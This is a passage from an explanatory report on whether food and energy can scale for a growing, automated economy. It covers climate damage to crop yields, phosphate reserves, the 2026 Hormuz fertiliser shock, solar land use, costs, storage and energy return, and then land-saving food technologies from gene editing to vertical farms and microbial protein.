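Andrew Hultgren and colleagues (2025) measured how farmers have adapted in practice, whereas earlier estimates of climate damage to crops tended to assume either no adaptation or perfect adaptation. They gathered harvest records for six staple crops from 12,658 regions in 54 countries and compared each region's yields in hotter and cooler years. They also examined how the damage from heat varied with a region's income, irrigation and usual climate. If farmers in hot places lose less in a heatwave, for example, farmers elsewhere can probably learn to do the same as their own climate warms.

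Even with adaptation, each extra degree of global warming reduces food production by about 120 calories per person per day. By 2050, yields would be about 8% lower than without climate change, whatever happens to emissions. By 2100, the loss would be 11% if emissions fell quickly and 24% if they kept rising. Adaptation and higher incomes would offset only about a third of the losses by then. Some of the largest losses are in rich grain regions such as the American Midwest, where farmers have had little reason to prepare for heat.

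These losses are relative to a world without warming, so yields could still rise. If cereal yields gained another 45 kilograms a year until 2050, they would be about 27% higher than today. An 8% loss would reduce that gain to about 17%, almost exactly as much as the population is expected to grow. This calculation is slightly too pessimistic, because warming already slowed the past trend and records of past harvests can't include varieties that breeders have yet to develop. But it suggests that warming could use up most of the margin over population growth that has allowed diets to improve.

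### The phosphorus peak that moved

Crops also need phosphorus, which farmers get mainly from mined phosphate rock. Nothing can replace it, because every living cell contains it. In 2009 Dana Cordell and colleagues fitted a Hubbert curve to the known reserves, then about 16 billion tonnes of rock, and forecast that production would peak around 2033.

The next year the International Fertilizer Development Center (IFDC), a research organisation, put world reserves of phosphate rock at 60 billion tonnes, mostly because it had raised the figure for Morocco about ninefold. The US Geological Survey adopted a similar total, and its latest estimate is 74 billion. That would last about 300 years at today's rate of mining, or about 140 years if use grew by 1% a year.

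The extra 40 billion tonnes came from IFDC's reinterpretation of old surveys, not from new discoveries. Critics argued that IFDC had counted rock as reserves without showing that companies could mine it at a profit. The forecast of an early peak was therefore a result of poor data, but the new figure is also uncertain. About two-thirds of the total is in Morocco and Western Sahara. Like copper, phosphorus can be reused. Much of what farmers apply ends up in manure, sewage and soil, and higher prices would make it worth recovering more.

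### The fertiliser shock of 2026

Nitrogen in the air won't run out, but the hydrogen in ammonia comes mostly from natural gas. Countries around the Persian Gulf have cheap gas and make a lot of urea, the most common nitrogen fertiliser. In May 2026 S&P Global forecast that the Middle East would supply 38.5% of the world's urea exports that year.

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz disrupted up to 3 million tonnes of fertiliser shipments a month, according to S&P Global's *FAO warns of crop yield losses from delayed fertilizer applications* (2026). Governments hold emergency stocks of oil but no coordinated reserve of fertiliser. Fertilizer Daily's *FAO warns Hormuz closure has become a critical failure point* (2026) reported that by June, urea from the Middle East cost 75% to 108% more than before the war. Farmers could use less and accept a smaller harvest, switch to crops such as soya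 that need less nitrogen, or pay the higher price and risk ruin.

Food prices hardly moved at first. IFDC (2026) reported that FAO's food price index in April was only 2% higher than a year earlier, and its cereal index 0.4% higher. People were still eating grain that farmers had grown with fertiliser from before the war.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, modelled the delayed effect with FAO. In the adverse scenario of the OECD's *Agricultural and food markets*, fertiliser costs 29% more than expected in 2026 and 17% more in 2027. Farmers in low-income countries use about 5% less of it in the first year, and their cereal harvest falls by 2.3%. Richer countries lose less than 1%, partly because their farmers can better afford the higher prices. Urea prices rose by much more than 29% for months, so the actual losses may be larger. OECD (2026) expects the cuts in fertiliser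 use to affect production in 2027, so that year's harvest will be a better test than 2026 food prices.

Blocked shipping, not depletion, caused the shortage, as with oil. But it shows how quickly a poor farmer can lose access to an input that is abundant worldwide.

### The next ten years and the yields that would settle the argument

In the joint OECD-FAO projection for 2026 to 2035, farm output grows by 13.3%, nearly twice as fast as population. Higher yields account for 73% of the growth in crop production, and planting the same land more often accounts for another 9%. Inflation-adjusted food prices stay level or fall. Cereal yields rise fastest in poorer countries, while in richer countries most yields grow by 0.5% a year or less because farmers there already use the best available methods. Sub-Saharan Africa's net imports of basic foods rise by 55%.

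The projection assumes normal weather and an average oil price of $75 a barrel in 2026. Brent crude was at $96 in early December, so the first years could easily turn out worse than projected, although a temporary shock would not necessarily change the trend.

Cereal yields are a simple way to judge who is right over a longer period. Suppose the area under cereals stays the same. Yields would have to reach about 5.3 tonnes per hectare to give 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s as much grain each as people have now, a gain of only 18 kilograms per hectare a year. Yields would have to rise by about 45 kilograms per hectare a year, the same as the past trend, to meet FAO's higher estimate of demand in 2050, which allows for richer diets.

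If the ten-year average gain fell below 18 kilograms while grain prices were high and farmers could get fertiliser, the pessimists would have strong evidence that food supply was reaching a limit. Low prices would make the same slowdown much less worrying, because farmers would have little reason to grow more. A gain of 45 kilograms a year into the 2040s would prove the optimists right, provided that farmers achieved it without draining more aquifers. A gain between these two figures would leave enough grain for everyone, but diets could keep improving only if people cleared more land or fed less of the harvest to animals.

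## Whether renewable energy can power a much larger economy

Farmers depend on natural gas for fertiliser, and the rest of the economy relies just as heavily on fossil fuels. Sunlight, wind, flowing water and the Earth's heat could replace those fuels if people can collect enough energy from them at a low enough cost.

### How much power the flows carry

Sunlight reaches the Earth's surface at a rate of about 95,000 TW, and about 27,000 TW of that falls on land. The world uses energy at a rate of 19 TW.

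Wind also gets its energy from the sun, which moves the air by heating it unevenly. Estimates of how much energy turbines could extract vary widely, because each turbine slows the air for those behind it. In 2011 Lee Miller and colleagues put the limit over land at 18 to 68 TW. In 2013 Kate Marvel and colleagues found a limit of more than 400 TW, but only with turbines spread over the whole planet, including the oceans.

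Dams produce about 0.5 TW and might one day produce three times as much. Heat flows out of the Earth at about 47 TW, but that is less than a tenth of a watt per square metre. Geothermal companies therefore draw mostly on heat that has built up in the rock over thousands of years. Some now use horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing, methods from the shale industry, to reach hot rock in places with no natural hot springs.

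Growing fuel takes far more land than generating solar power. A field of maize yields about 0.3 watts per square metre as ethanol, and a solar farm can produce about 50 times that. Wind can contribute a lot, but only sunlight is plentiful enough to supply many times the world's present energy use.

### The land that solar panels need

Suppose a solar farm stands in a place as sunny as southern Spain, where sunlight averages about 200 watts per square metre over day, night and all seasons. The panels convert 22% of it into electricity. Heat, dust and wiring waste 15% of that, and the panels cover 40% of the ground, because rows need gaps to avoid shading each other. The average output per square metre of land is then

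200 × 0.22 × 0.85 × 0.40 ≈ 15 watts

| | 20 TW | 100 TW |
|---|---|---|
| Land needed | 1.3 million km² | 6.7 million km² |
| As a share of the Sahara (about 9 million km²) | 15% | 74% |
| As a share of the world's cropland (16 million km²) | 8% | 42% |
| Compared with built-up land (1.5 million km²) | 0.9 times | 4.4 times |

Mark Bolinger and Greta Bolinger found in 2022 that American solar farms typically produced 11 to 13 watts per square metre. At those rates, the areas in the table would be a fifth to a third larger. Some panels could go on buildings. Siddharth Joshi and colleagues estimated in 2021 that the world's rooftops could supply 27,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, or about 3 TW. The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Global electricity demand to accelerate as renewables become largest electricity source* (2026).

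The world has enough land for 20 TW, but some countries don't have much to spare. If everyone in Bangladesh used as much energy as the average person in the European Union, solar farms would cover about 30% of the country. Bangladesh would probably have to import some of its energy or build nuclear plants.

### How much energy people need

Joel Millward-Hopkins and colleagues calculated in 2020 how little energy could give everyone a decent life. They listed what each person would need, including 15 square metres of comfortable living space, enough food, a phone, health care, schooling and several thousand kilometres of travel a year. With the most efficient technology available, this came to about 15 gigajoules per person a year, or about 5 TW for 10.3 billion people. Jarmo Kikstra and colleagues reached almost the same total in 2021. They also estimated that building the missing homes,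 roads and clinics would take a one-off amount of energy equal to less than three-quarters of what the world's consumers use in a year.

These studies assume excellent equipment and very little inequality. Robert Jackson and colleagues looked instead at what 140 countries had achieved. They reported in 2022 that life expectancy, infant survival and other measures of wellbeing improved with energy use up to about 75 gigajoules per person a year, but very little beyond that. Supplying that much to 10.3 billion people would take about 25 TW. The world average in 2025 was 73 gigajoules, so unequal distribution is a large part of the present problem.

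The 38 TW needed to supply everyone at today's EU level, and the 88 TW needed at the US level, include a lot of waste heat. A petrol car turns about a quarter of its fuel's energy into motion, while an electric car converts most of the energy in its battery. A heat pump, which moves warmth indoors from the outside air, delivers about three units of heat for each unit of electricity. If electrification halved the energy required, 20 TW would be enough to give everyone a European standard of living. The 100 TW case would supply everyone at the US level even without these savings.

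Sunlight therefore easily passes the weaker test of abundance, but it can't pass the stronger one if energy use has to keep growing. Covering all the world's land with today's panels would yield about 5,000 TW, and energy use growing at 1.4% a year would reach that level in about 400 years.

### Why solar panels and batteries get cheaper

In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of making an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. Economists call that percentage the learning rate:

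C = C₀ × (x/x₀)^(−b)

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

Here x is cumulative production, C is the cost at that point, and C₀ and x₀ are the starting values. For solar panels the learning rate has been about 20%, which makes b about 0.32, so the price halves after roughly three doublings of cumulative production. Manufacturers cut costs by sawing silicon into thinner slices, making panels more efficient and building bigger factories. In today's money, solar panels cost more than $100 per watt in 1976. By 2025 Chinese factories were charging about 10 cents per watt, though many were losing money at that price.

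The International Renewable Energy Agency put the average cost of electricity from new solar farms at 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024. Battery costs fall by a similar percentage to solar costs each time cumulative production doubles. The research firm BloombergNEF reported in December 2025 that battery packs for storing grid power cost $70 per kilowatt-hour of capacity, 45% less than a year earlier.

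By the end of 2025, the world had installed nearly 3 TW of solar panels, measured by their output in full sun. The panels in the land example average only about 17% of their full-sun output, so an average output of 20 TW would take about 118 TW of panels, or 5.3 more doublings of installed capacity. If prices kept falling 20% with each doubling, panels would then cost about 31% of today's price.

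Learning rates are only a pattern in past data and may not continue. Cheaper panels also attract more buyers, so part of the link between production and price comes from low prices increasing production. Panels are now a small part of the cost of a solar farm, which also needs steel frames, wiring, land and labour. Rooftop systems cost more than twice as much in the United States as in Australia, although the panels are much the same, largely because American installers spend more on permits and finding customers. Robots could make installation cheaper, but they wouldn't make planning offices approve projects faster.

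### Official forecasts of solar power

Solar forecasters, like most oil forecasters, underestimated future supply. In 2009 the IEA projected that the world would have 244 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016 and had about 12 times as much by the end of 2025. Rupert Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and none exceeded 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year.

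Hubbert treated the total supply of oil as fixed, while many energy modellers assumed that solar installations would level off or that costs would soon stop falling. The IEA says its scenarios are not forecasts. That is a fair defence of any single edition, but the scenarios erred in the same direction for more than a decade, and investors and governments relied on them.

The agency's later projections were much higher. *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030* (Evans and Viisainen, 2024) reports that the 2024 Outlook projected solar output would quadruple by 2030 and solar would become the largest source of electricity by 2033. In 2025 companies installed a record 800 GW of renewable capacity, according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems. The IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* reports that solar met over a quarter of the growth in world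 energy demand.

*IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) describes the agency's latest forecast, for 2026 to 2031. The forecast implies about 600 GW of new solar a year, roughly the rate the industry had already reached. This could be another underestimate, but there are now better reasons to expect a slowdown. On sunny days in Spain and California, solar farms often produce more than the grid can use, so the price of electricity drops to zero and operators switch panels off.

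How long solar would take to reach 20 TW depends heavily on whether annual installations keep growing. Solar output rose by about 600 TWh in 2025, and Xinhua reports that the IEA expects a similar rise in 2026. At that pace, it would take nearly 300 years. If the yearly increase itself grew by 10% a year, it would take about 36 years, ignoring the need to replace old panels.

### Night and winter

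Batteries can already carry solar power through the night at a moderate cost. Ember estimated in October 2025 that a complete battery installation cost about $125 per kilowatt-hour of capacity in most countries. If the battery lasts 15 years and charges fully every day, each kilowatt-hour of capacity delivers about 5,500 kilowatt-hours over its life. Storage then adds about 2.3 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour delivered, before interest and losses.

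The same battery would be far too expensive for storing summer solar power until winter. Charged once a year, it would deliver only 15 kilowatt-hours over 15 years for each kilowatt-hour of capacity, and each kilowatt-hour delivered would cost more than $8.

In another 2025 study, Ember calculated that 6 GW of solar panels with 17 gigawatt-hours of batteries near Las Vegas could meet 97% of a constant 1 GW demand, at $104 per megawatt-hour. In Birmingham, England, a similar system would meet only 62%. Britain gets several times as much sunlight in June as in December, and people need the most heat in winter.

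Wind helps a great deal because it blows harder in the European winter, but some years are much calmer than others. In 2023, the Royal Society modelled Britain's supply using 37 years of weather data and found that the country might need up to 100 TWh of storage if it ran almost entirely on wind and solar. At $125 per kilowatt-hour, batteries with that capacity would cost $12.5 trillion, more than three times Britain's annual economic output.

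The Royal Society instead proposed using surplus electricity to split water and storing the hydrogen in underground salt caverns. Turning electricity into hydrogen and back wastes about 60% of it, but a cavern costs very little per unit of energy stored. The Royal Society estimated that power from the whole system would cost an average of £52 to £92 per megawatt-hour in 2050, in 2021 prices. British wholesale power averaged about £46 in the 2010s. If those estimates are right, the need to cover winter raises the price of renewable power but doesn't rule it out. But the estimates depend on equipment that nobody has yet built on such a scale.

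Winter is much less of a problem for countries near the equator. Japan Beyond Coal's *Global Energy is Shifting* reports the IEA's finding that 80% of the growth in energy use to 2035 will occur in regions with strong sunlight.

### Moving the power

Power lines can reduce the need for storage by connecting places with different weather. High-voltage direct-current lines lose only about 3% of their power per thousand kilometres, so the Sahara could supply Germany at a tolerable loss. German governments might still hesitate to depend on lines that a foreign government could shut down.

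Grids also have to stay stable from one second to the next. Coal, gas and nuclear plants have heavy spinning generators, and when one plant fails, the momentum of the others gives operators a few seconds to respond. Solar panels have no such momentum, so their inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current, need special controls to steady the grid. Spain and Portugal suffered a blackout in April 2025 when voltage rose out of control. Investigators found that too few plants were actively controlling the voltage, which Spanish rules had left to conventional power stations. Solar farms with suitable inverters can also control voltage, so this was a failure of rules and equipment more than a limit on solar power.

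Connecting new plants is slower than building them. According to the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, more than 2,500 GW of projects are stuck in queues for a grid connection, including solar farms, batteries and large consumers such as data centres. The same report forecasts that solar and wind will grow from 17% of world electricity to 27% by 2030, so grid operators will have to handle a much larger share of variable power.

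### Steel, cement, ships and aircraft

Electricity supplies only about a fifth of the energy that consumers use, according to the IEA's *As risks multiply in a world thirsty for energy*. Switching most of the rest to electricity is fairly simple in principle, because electric cars and heat pumps already exist, but some uses are harder to switch.

- **Steel:** Blast furnaces use carbon from coal to strip oxygen from iron ore. Hydrogen can do the same job, at a cost of about 3.5 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne of steel. Melting scrap takes about a seventh as much.
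- **Cement:** An electric kiln could replace the burning fuel, but more than half of the carbon dioxide comes from the limestone itself. Manufacturers would have to capture that gas or change the recipe.
- **Ships:** Batteries work for ferries. Ocean-going ships would need a fuel such as ammonia or methanol, which companies can make from hydrogen.
- **Aircraft:** Jet fuel holds about 40 times as much energy per kilogram as a battery pack. Long-haul airlines would need synthetic fuel made from hydrogen and captured carbon dioxide, which wastes more than half of the electricity.

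The energy needed is large but manageable. Making all of today's steel with hydrogen and all of today's jet fuel from electricity would take roughly 14,600 TWh a year, about half of the world's current electricity use. Based on the land example above, solar farms covering an area the size of Bulgaria could produce it. Cost is a more serious obstacle. Synthetic jet fuel is still several times as expensive as conventional jet fuel, so flying would probably be one of the last things to become cheap in a solar-powered economy.

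### Whether renewables return enough energy

Energy payback time is how long an energy system must run to produce the energy used to build it. For modern solar panels it is about a year, according to Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems, and less in very sunny places. A panel that lasts 30 years and has a payback time of one year has an energy return of 30 to 1.

Some researchers think the real energy return is far too low to sustain a rich society. In 2013 Pedro Prieto and Charles Hall estimated that Spanish solar farms returned only about 2.5 units of energy for each unit used. They included the energy needed for fences, security guards, accountants and much else that other studies leave out. Daniel Weissbach and colleagues calculated a return of 1.6 for German solar power with storage, and thought a modern economy needed at least 7. In 2016 Ferruccio Ferroni and Robert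 Hopkirk put the return for Swiss panels at 0.8, which would mean the panels never produce as much energy as was used to make them.

Marco Raugei and colleagues replied that Ferroni and Hopkirk had used outdated data and counted some energy inputs twice. They recalculated the Swiss figure as roughly 7 to 10. Critics of solar power also tend to compare a complete solar installation with oil at the well, before it is refined or delivered. Paul Brockway and colleagues showed in 2019 that fossil fuels return only about 6 units of energy for each unit invested when researchers measure the energy that reaches customers, and today's rich societies already run on that return.

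Prieto and Hall were right that storage and surplus panels reduce the energy return. Suppose panels return 20 to 1, the batteries take as much energy to make as the panels do, and a fifth of the output is wasted. The return then falls to 16 to 2, or 8 to 1, which still leaves 87.5% of the energy for other uses. The result would be worse in a cloudy country that stored much of its power as hydrogen, but panels have improved a good deal since their Spanish study. A low energy return is therefore a reason to build in sunny places first, but a weak argument against solar power in general.

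### What the IEA expects after the Hormuz crisis

Governments that lost oil and gas supplies in 2026 have a new reason to prefer energy from their own territory. In its 2026 *World Energy Outlook*, the IEA expects renewables, led by solar, and nuclear power to benefit most, according to World Nuclear News' *Energy crisis reinforces comeback of nuclear power, says IEA* (2026). Evans reports that renewables are set to become the world's largest source of energy in the early 2040s, and that carbon dioxide emissions might have peaked in 2025. The IEA's analysis still puts the world on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century.

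Electricity use is growing much faster than total energy use. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* expects it to grow at least 2.5 times as fast, and Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report* says world electricity use will nearly double by 2050. Renewables should pass coal as the largest source of electricity in 2026. At the UN climate talks in November 2026, however, governments failed to adopt a goal for electricity to supply 35% of final energy use by 2035.

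Evans reports that cooling will overtake heating in 2026 and account for 40% of growth over the next decade, measured by useful energy (the heat, motion or light that people actually get). This should suit solar power, because people need the most cooling when the sun is strong, though they also run air conditioners on hot nights.

Renewables could become the largest source of energy and still fall far short of supplying all of it. So far, they have mostly met new demand, while the world has kept burning about as much fossil fuel as before.

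### Electricity for data centres

Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, about 1.7% of the world's electricity, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that they will use 950 TWh in 2030. Their demand rose by 17% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, while world electricity demand rose by 3%. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by half.

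The trade publication Enlit World reports that the electricity needed for each AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. AI's total electricity use rose anyway, which looks like the effect Jevons described for coal, where greater efficiency increased total use. Efficiency explains only part of the rise, because AI systems also became more capable and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on new data centres.

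The extra 465 TWh that data centres will need between 2025 and 2030 is less than the solar power added in 2025 alone. The difficulty is getting a lot of power to one place, day and night, within a year or two. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines among the bottlenecks. For now, data centres are a severe problem for some local grids but a small one for the world's energy supply. A fully automated economy, however, could need vastly more computing.

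### Nuclear fission and fusion

Nuclear plants run through the night and winter and need little land, so they suit crowded or cloudy countries. They supply 9% of the world's electricity. World Nuclear News reports that companies were building nearly 90 GW of new capacity in mid-2026, the most in more than 35 years. Under stated policies, the IEA expects nuclear capacity to grow from 420 GW in 2024 to 886 GW in 2050.

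Even 886 GW of nuclear capacity would provide only about 0.8 TW on average, or 4% of a 20 TW supply. Fission could grow much larger if builders cut costs, but recent reactors in the United States and western Europe have run years late and far over budget. China and South Korea have built them more cheaply, which suggests that the high cost isn't physically unavoidable.

Fusion joins light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones. In December 2022 an American laboratory got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a pellet after hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. Plans for abundance don't need to rely on fusion. A working fusion plant would have an enormous supply of fuel, but it would also be complicated and might produce expensive electricity.

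### The price of steady power under cloudy skies

Whether renewables can run an economy by themselves depends most on what constant power costs in places such as Britain, northern Germany and Japan. Models can't settle this, because their results depend on guesses about storage costs and rare weather. Contracts would be much better evidence, for example if several companies agreed to supply a factory in northern Germany with the same amount of power every hour for 15 years, using only wind, solar and storage, and to pay heavy penalties for any shortfall.

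If suppliers in cloudy countries could provide renewable power through the winter without subsidies for about $100 per megawatt-hour, close to Ember's figure for Las Vegas, winter would no longer be a serious objection. If their best offers were still several hundred dollars after another decade of cheaper batteries, these countries would need nuclear power, imported energy or some continued use of gas. Steelmakers and other heavy users of energy would have good reason to move to sunnier countries. Much of the world could still have plenty of energy, since most of the growth in demand is in places with strong sunlight.

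Panel and battery prices could be used to test the claim that solar equipment produces little more energy than it takes to make. If the claim were true, a long rise in fuel prices would raise the prices of panels and batteries almost proportionally. If their prices barely changed, or if factories running mainly on solar power could match their competitors' prices, the claim would be very hard to defend.

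## Whether technology can produce food with far less land

Solar farms covering an area equal to 8% of the world's cropland could supply more energy than people use today. Crops use sunlight much less efficiently, which is a large part of why farming takes up so much land. If people could make food from sunlight more efficiently, land would limit an automated economy much less.

### From sunlight to seed

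Zhu, Long and Ort (2010), in *Improving Photosynthetic Efficiency for Greater Yield*, calculated how much of the energy in sunlight a leaf could store under ideal conditions. Plants can use only visible light, which carries about half of that energy. Leaves reflect some of this light or let it through. Blue photons carry more energy than red ones, but a leaf gets the same chemical work from each, and the excess turns to heat. Thermodynamics limits how much of the remaining energy can do chemical work, and making sugar uses up at least half of that.

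In wheat, rice and soya, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide often captures oxygen instead, and the plant uses energy to correct this. Biologists call this photorespiration. Maize and sugar cane avoid it by concentrating carbon dioxide around the enzyme, but they then need extra energy to make sugar. Every plant also burns some of its sugar to stay alive.

| Energy left after each step | Wheat, rice, soya | Maize, sugar cane |
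|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching the leaf | 100% | 100% |
| Usable wavelengths | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Light the leaf absorbs | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| After excess energy turns to heat | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| Energy available for chemical work | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| Energy stored in sugar | 12.6% | 8.5% |
| After photorespiration | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| After the plant's own respiration | 4.6% | 6.0% |

*Improving crop yield potential* reports that in good field conditions, crops like wheat store only about 2% of the sunlight and crops like maize about 3%. People can't eat most of the stalks, leaves and roots, and fields are bare or half-covered for much of the year. Zhu and colleagues report that a modern soya crop in Illinois intercepted 89% of the usable light during the season, stored 3.2% of that and put 60% of the stored energy into its seeds. The crop yielded 10.6 megajoules of soya per square metre, about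 0.2% of the roughly 5,500 megajoules of sunlight that a square metre of Illinois gets in a full year.

*Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production can use land and sunlight more efficiently* (Leger, Matassa and colleagues, 2021) examined 628 solar farms and found that the typical one turned 4.9% of the sunlight on its land, including the gaps between panels, into electricity. That is about 25 times the soya figure, but electricity is not food. *Comparing Photosynthetic and Photovoltaic Efficiencies and Recognizing the Potential for Improvement* (Blankenship, Tiede and Barber, 2011) made a fairer comparison by adding equipment that uses the electricity to split water and store the energy as hydrogen. Together, the panels and equipment stored 10 to 11% of the sunlight that hit the panels, whereas crops rarely store more than 1% over a year.

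### The land that feeds animals

An adult could get enough calories from about 565 square metres of wheat at the world's average yield. The world has about 1,900 square metres of cropland and 3,900 of pasture per person. Raising animals accounts for most of the difference, because they use most of what they eat to move and keep warm. Alon Shepon and colleagues estimated in 2016 that American cattle turn about 3% of the calories in their feed into beef, and chickens turn about 13% into meat.

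Joseph Poore and Thomas Nemecek calculated in 2018 that meat, fish farming, eggs and dairy take up 83% of farmland but provide only 18% of people's calories and 37% of their protein. If everyone gave up animal products, farmers would need about 3.1 billion fewer hectares, or 76% less land. Halving consumption of these products would save about two-thirds as much land if people stopped buying from the highest-emitting producers.

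Most of the land saved would be pasture, much of which is too dry, steep or cold for crops. The use of arable land would fall by only 19%. A change of diet could therefore free a very large area for forests or solar panels, but a much smaller area for growing food.

Eating less meat needs no new technology, but it may be the hardest change to bring about. Godfray, Poore and Ritchie (2024), in *Opportunities to produce food from substantially less land*, note that people in rich countries eat about as much meat as before or slightly less, while consumption in middle-income countries is rising. They expect plant-based substitutes to save a lot of land within a few decades. Sales so far are less encouraging. Revenue at Beyond Meat, one of the best-known makers of plant-based burgers, fell by about 30% between 2021 and 2024.

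### Better harvests from existing fields

Farmers could also save land by closing the yield gap with methods that already exist. Nathaniel Mueller and colleagues estimated in 2012 that better use of fertiliser and water could raise harvests of most major crops by 45 to 70%. At those yields, farmers could grow today's harvest on 31 to 41% less land.

The best large-scale evidence comes from China, where Zhenling Cui and colleagues helped some 21 million small farmers choose better seeds, sowing dates and fertiliser doses between 2005 and 2015. They based their advice on more than 13,000 field trials. Grain yields rose by about 11%, and the farmers used around a sixth less nitrogen. The gain was modest because Chinese yields were already fairly high. In sub-Saharan Africa, maize farmers typically get about a fifth of what their land could produce with the rain it receives. They have the most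 to gain, if they can get fertiliser and the credit to buy it.

So far, farm robots have saved labour and chemicals more than land. John Deere says its camera-guided sprayers, which target weeds and skip bare ground, cut herbicide use by 59% on more than a million acres in 2024. In Africa, cheap weeding robots could raise yields, because families who weed by hand often can't finish before the weeds damage the crop.

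Robots might also make it practical to grow several crops together. Mixed crops use light and nutrients more fully, and in field experiments they have needed 16 to 29% less land than the same crops grown separately. Large farms rarely mix crops because a combine harvester can't easily pick one and leave another. A robot that could pick selectively and cheaply could let large farms save land this way, though it would have to work as reliably in mud and dust as the combine does.

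### Gene editing and faster photosynthesis

Plant breeders have already made crops intercept most of the available light and put much of their energy into grain. Zhu and colleagues therefore expect further gains to come mostly from improving photosynthesis, which they think could more than double the yields crops are capable of.

Researchers tested whether more photosynthesis produces more food by growing soya in an open field and raising the carbon dioxide in the air around it from 380 to 550 parts per million. Photosynthesis increased by 23% and the harvest by 15%. Engineers would have to achieve the same effect by changing the plant.

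One approach changes how leaves protect themselves from strong sunlight. In full sun, a leaf sheds excess energy as heat, and it keeps doing so for several minutes after a cloud or another leaf shades it. Johannes Kromdijk and colleagues added genes that made tobacco leaves readjust faster, and in 2016 they reported that the plants grew 14 to 20% larger in the field. Paul South and colleagues instead gave tobacco a shorter chemical route for photorespiration, and in 2019 they reported a gain of about 40%.

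Tobacco is easy to modify, but it isn't a food crop. In 2022 Amanda De Souza and colleagues reported that soya with the faster-adjusting leaves yielded 24.5% more seed on average in a 2020 trial. They found no significant gain in a 2021 trial, after a storm flattened plants.

Merritt Khaipho-Burch and colleagues argued in 2023 that scientists were overselling such results. Small plots can exaggerate yields, and a gain in one place may disappear in another, so they called for trials over several years and many sites. The seed company Corteva tested 1,671 genes in maize and found only 22 worth pursuing. One of its better-tested genes raised maize yields by roughly 3 to 5%. The critics have the better case on present evidence. A 10% gain over the best commercial varieties across dozens of farms and at least three seasons would be much stronger evidence than another 40% gain in tobacco.

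Gene editing usually makes a smaller change, altering a plant's own DNA at a chosen point. India approved its first two edited rice varieties in May 2025, and government scientists said one yielded 19% more. Critics replied that the official trial results showed no consistent advantage.

Governments have been relaxing their rules on gene-edited crops. England opened a simpler approval system in November 2025. A month later, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to exempt plants with a limited number of edits from most of the law on genetically modified crops. American developers can sell many edited plants without a special permit, although a federal court struck down the agriculture department's main rule on them in December 2024. These changes do little for the tobacco and soya in the photosynthesis trials, which contain genes from other species.

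### Crops under lamps

Indoor farmers can stack crops in layers, harvest all year and keep out pests and bad weather. Senthold Asseng and colleagues calculated in 2020 that ten layers of wheat could yield 700 tonnes per hectare a year, 220 times the world average, according to *The Impact of a Six-Hour Light–Dark Cycle on Wheat Ear Emergence*. They started from an experiment in which wheat under bright lamps produced 14 tonnes per hectare in 70 days. Five such harvests a year would give 70 tonnes per hectare from one layer and 700 from ten. *Positive impact of hydroponics and artificial light on yield and quality* gives their estimate for a hundred layers under ideal conditions as 6,000 times the field yield. Nobody has built either farm, and the team did not expect indoor wheat to be profitable soon.

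The obstacle is electricity. A day's food for one person contains about 2,150 calories, or 2.5 kilowatt-hours of energy. Suppose the lamps turn 60% of their electricity into light and the crop performs as well as the Illinois soya. The share of the electricity that ends up in food is then

0.60 × 0.89 × 0.032 × 0.60 ≈ 0.010

Growing one person's daily calories under lamps would take about 240 kilowatt-hours, roughly 25 times the electricity the average person now uses in a day. Lamps that were 70% efficient and a crop that reached its theoretical limit in ordinary air would reduce this to 63 kilowatt-hours, and adding carbon dioxide could reduce it somewhat further. Even at 63 kilowatt-hours, feeding everyone this way would take about 21 terawatts, more than the world's total energy supply.

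A kilogram of wheat would need between 100 and 380 kilowatt-hours on the same assumptions. At 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average cost of power from new solar farms, the electricity alone would cost $4 to $16. Wheat usually sells for about 25 cents a kilogram. Godfray and colleagues estimate that indoor wheat would cost perhaps 50 times as much as outdoor wheat, which is within this range.

Growing wheat indoors might not save land. If one person's wheat takes 240 kilowatt-hours a day to grow, it would need about 680 square metres of solar farm in a sunny place, more than the 565 square metres of wheat field it would replace. The panels could stand in a desert, and a better crop would need fewer of them. But turning sunlight into electricity and back into light wastes most of the advantage that panels have over leaves.

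Lettuce is better suited than wheat to growing under lamps because it is nearly all water. A kilogram of lettuce has about 150 calories, compared with 3,400 for wheat, but sells for much more. Vertical farms produced 6.88 kilograms of lettuce per square metre, against 1.88 in the field, according to *Let-Us Investigate; A Meta-Analysis of Influencing Factors on Lettuce Crop Yields*.

Even so, many of these companies have failed. AeroFarms filed for bankruptcy in 2023. Bowery Farming, which investors had valued at $2.3 billion, closed in 2024. Plenty, which had raised nearly $1 billion, filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 and later concentrated on strawberries. Godfray and colleagues attribute several earlier failures to the rise in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. They also note that herbs and vegetables occupy just 4% of farmland, so even a thriving industry would save little land.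 Greenhouses, which use free sunlight, already produce more than 500 tonnes of tomatoes per hectare, at least 15 times the outdoor yield.

### Protein from hydrogen and air

Some bacteria get their energy by combining hydrogen with oxygen instead of from light, and use it to build their cells from carbon dioxide. A company can make the hydrogen by splitting water with electricity, then grow the bacteria in a steel tank with some ammonia and minerals. The dried cells are more than half protein.

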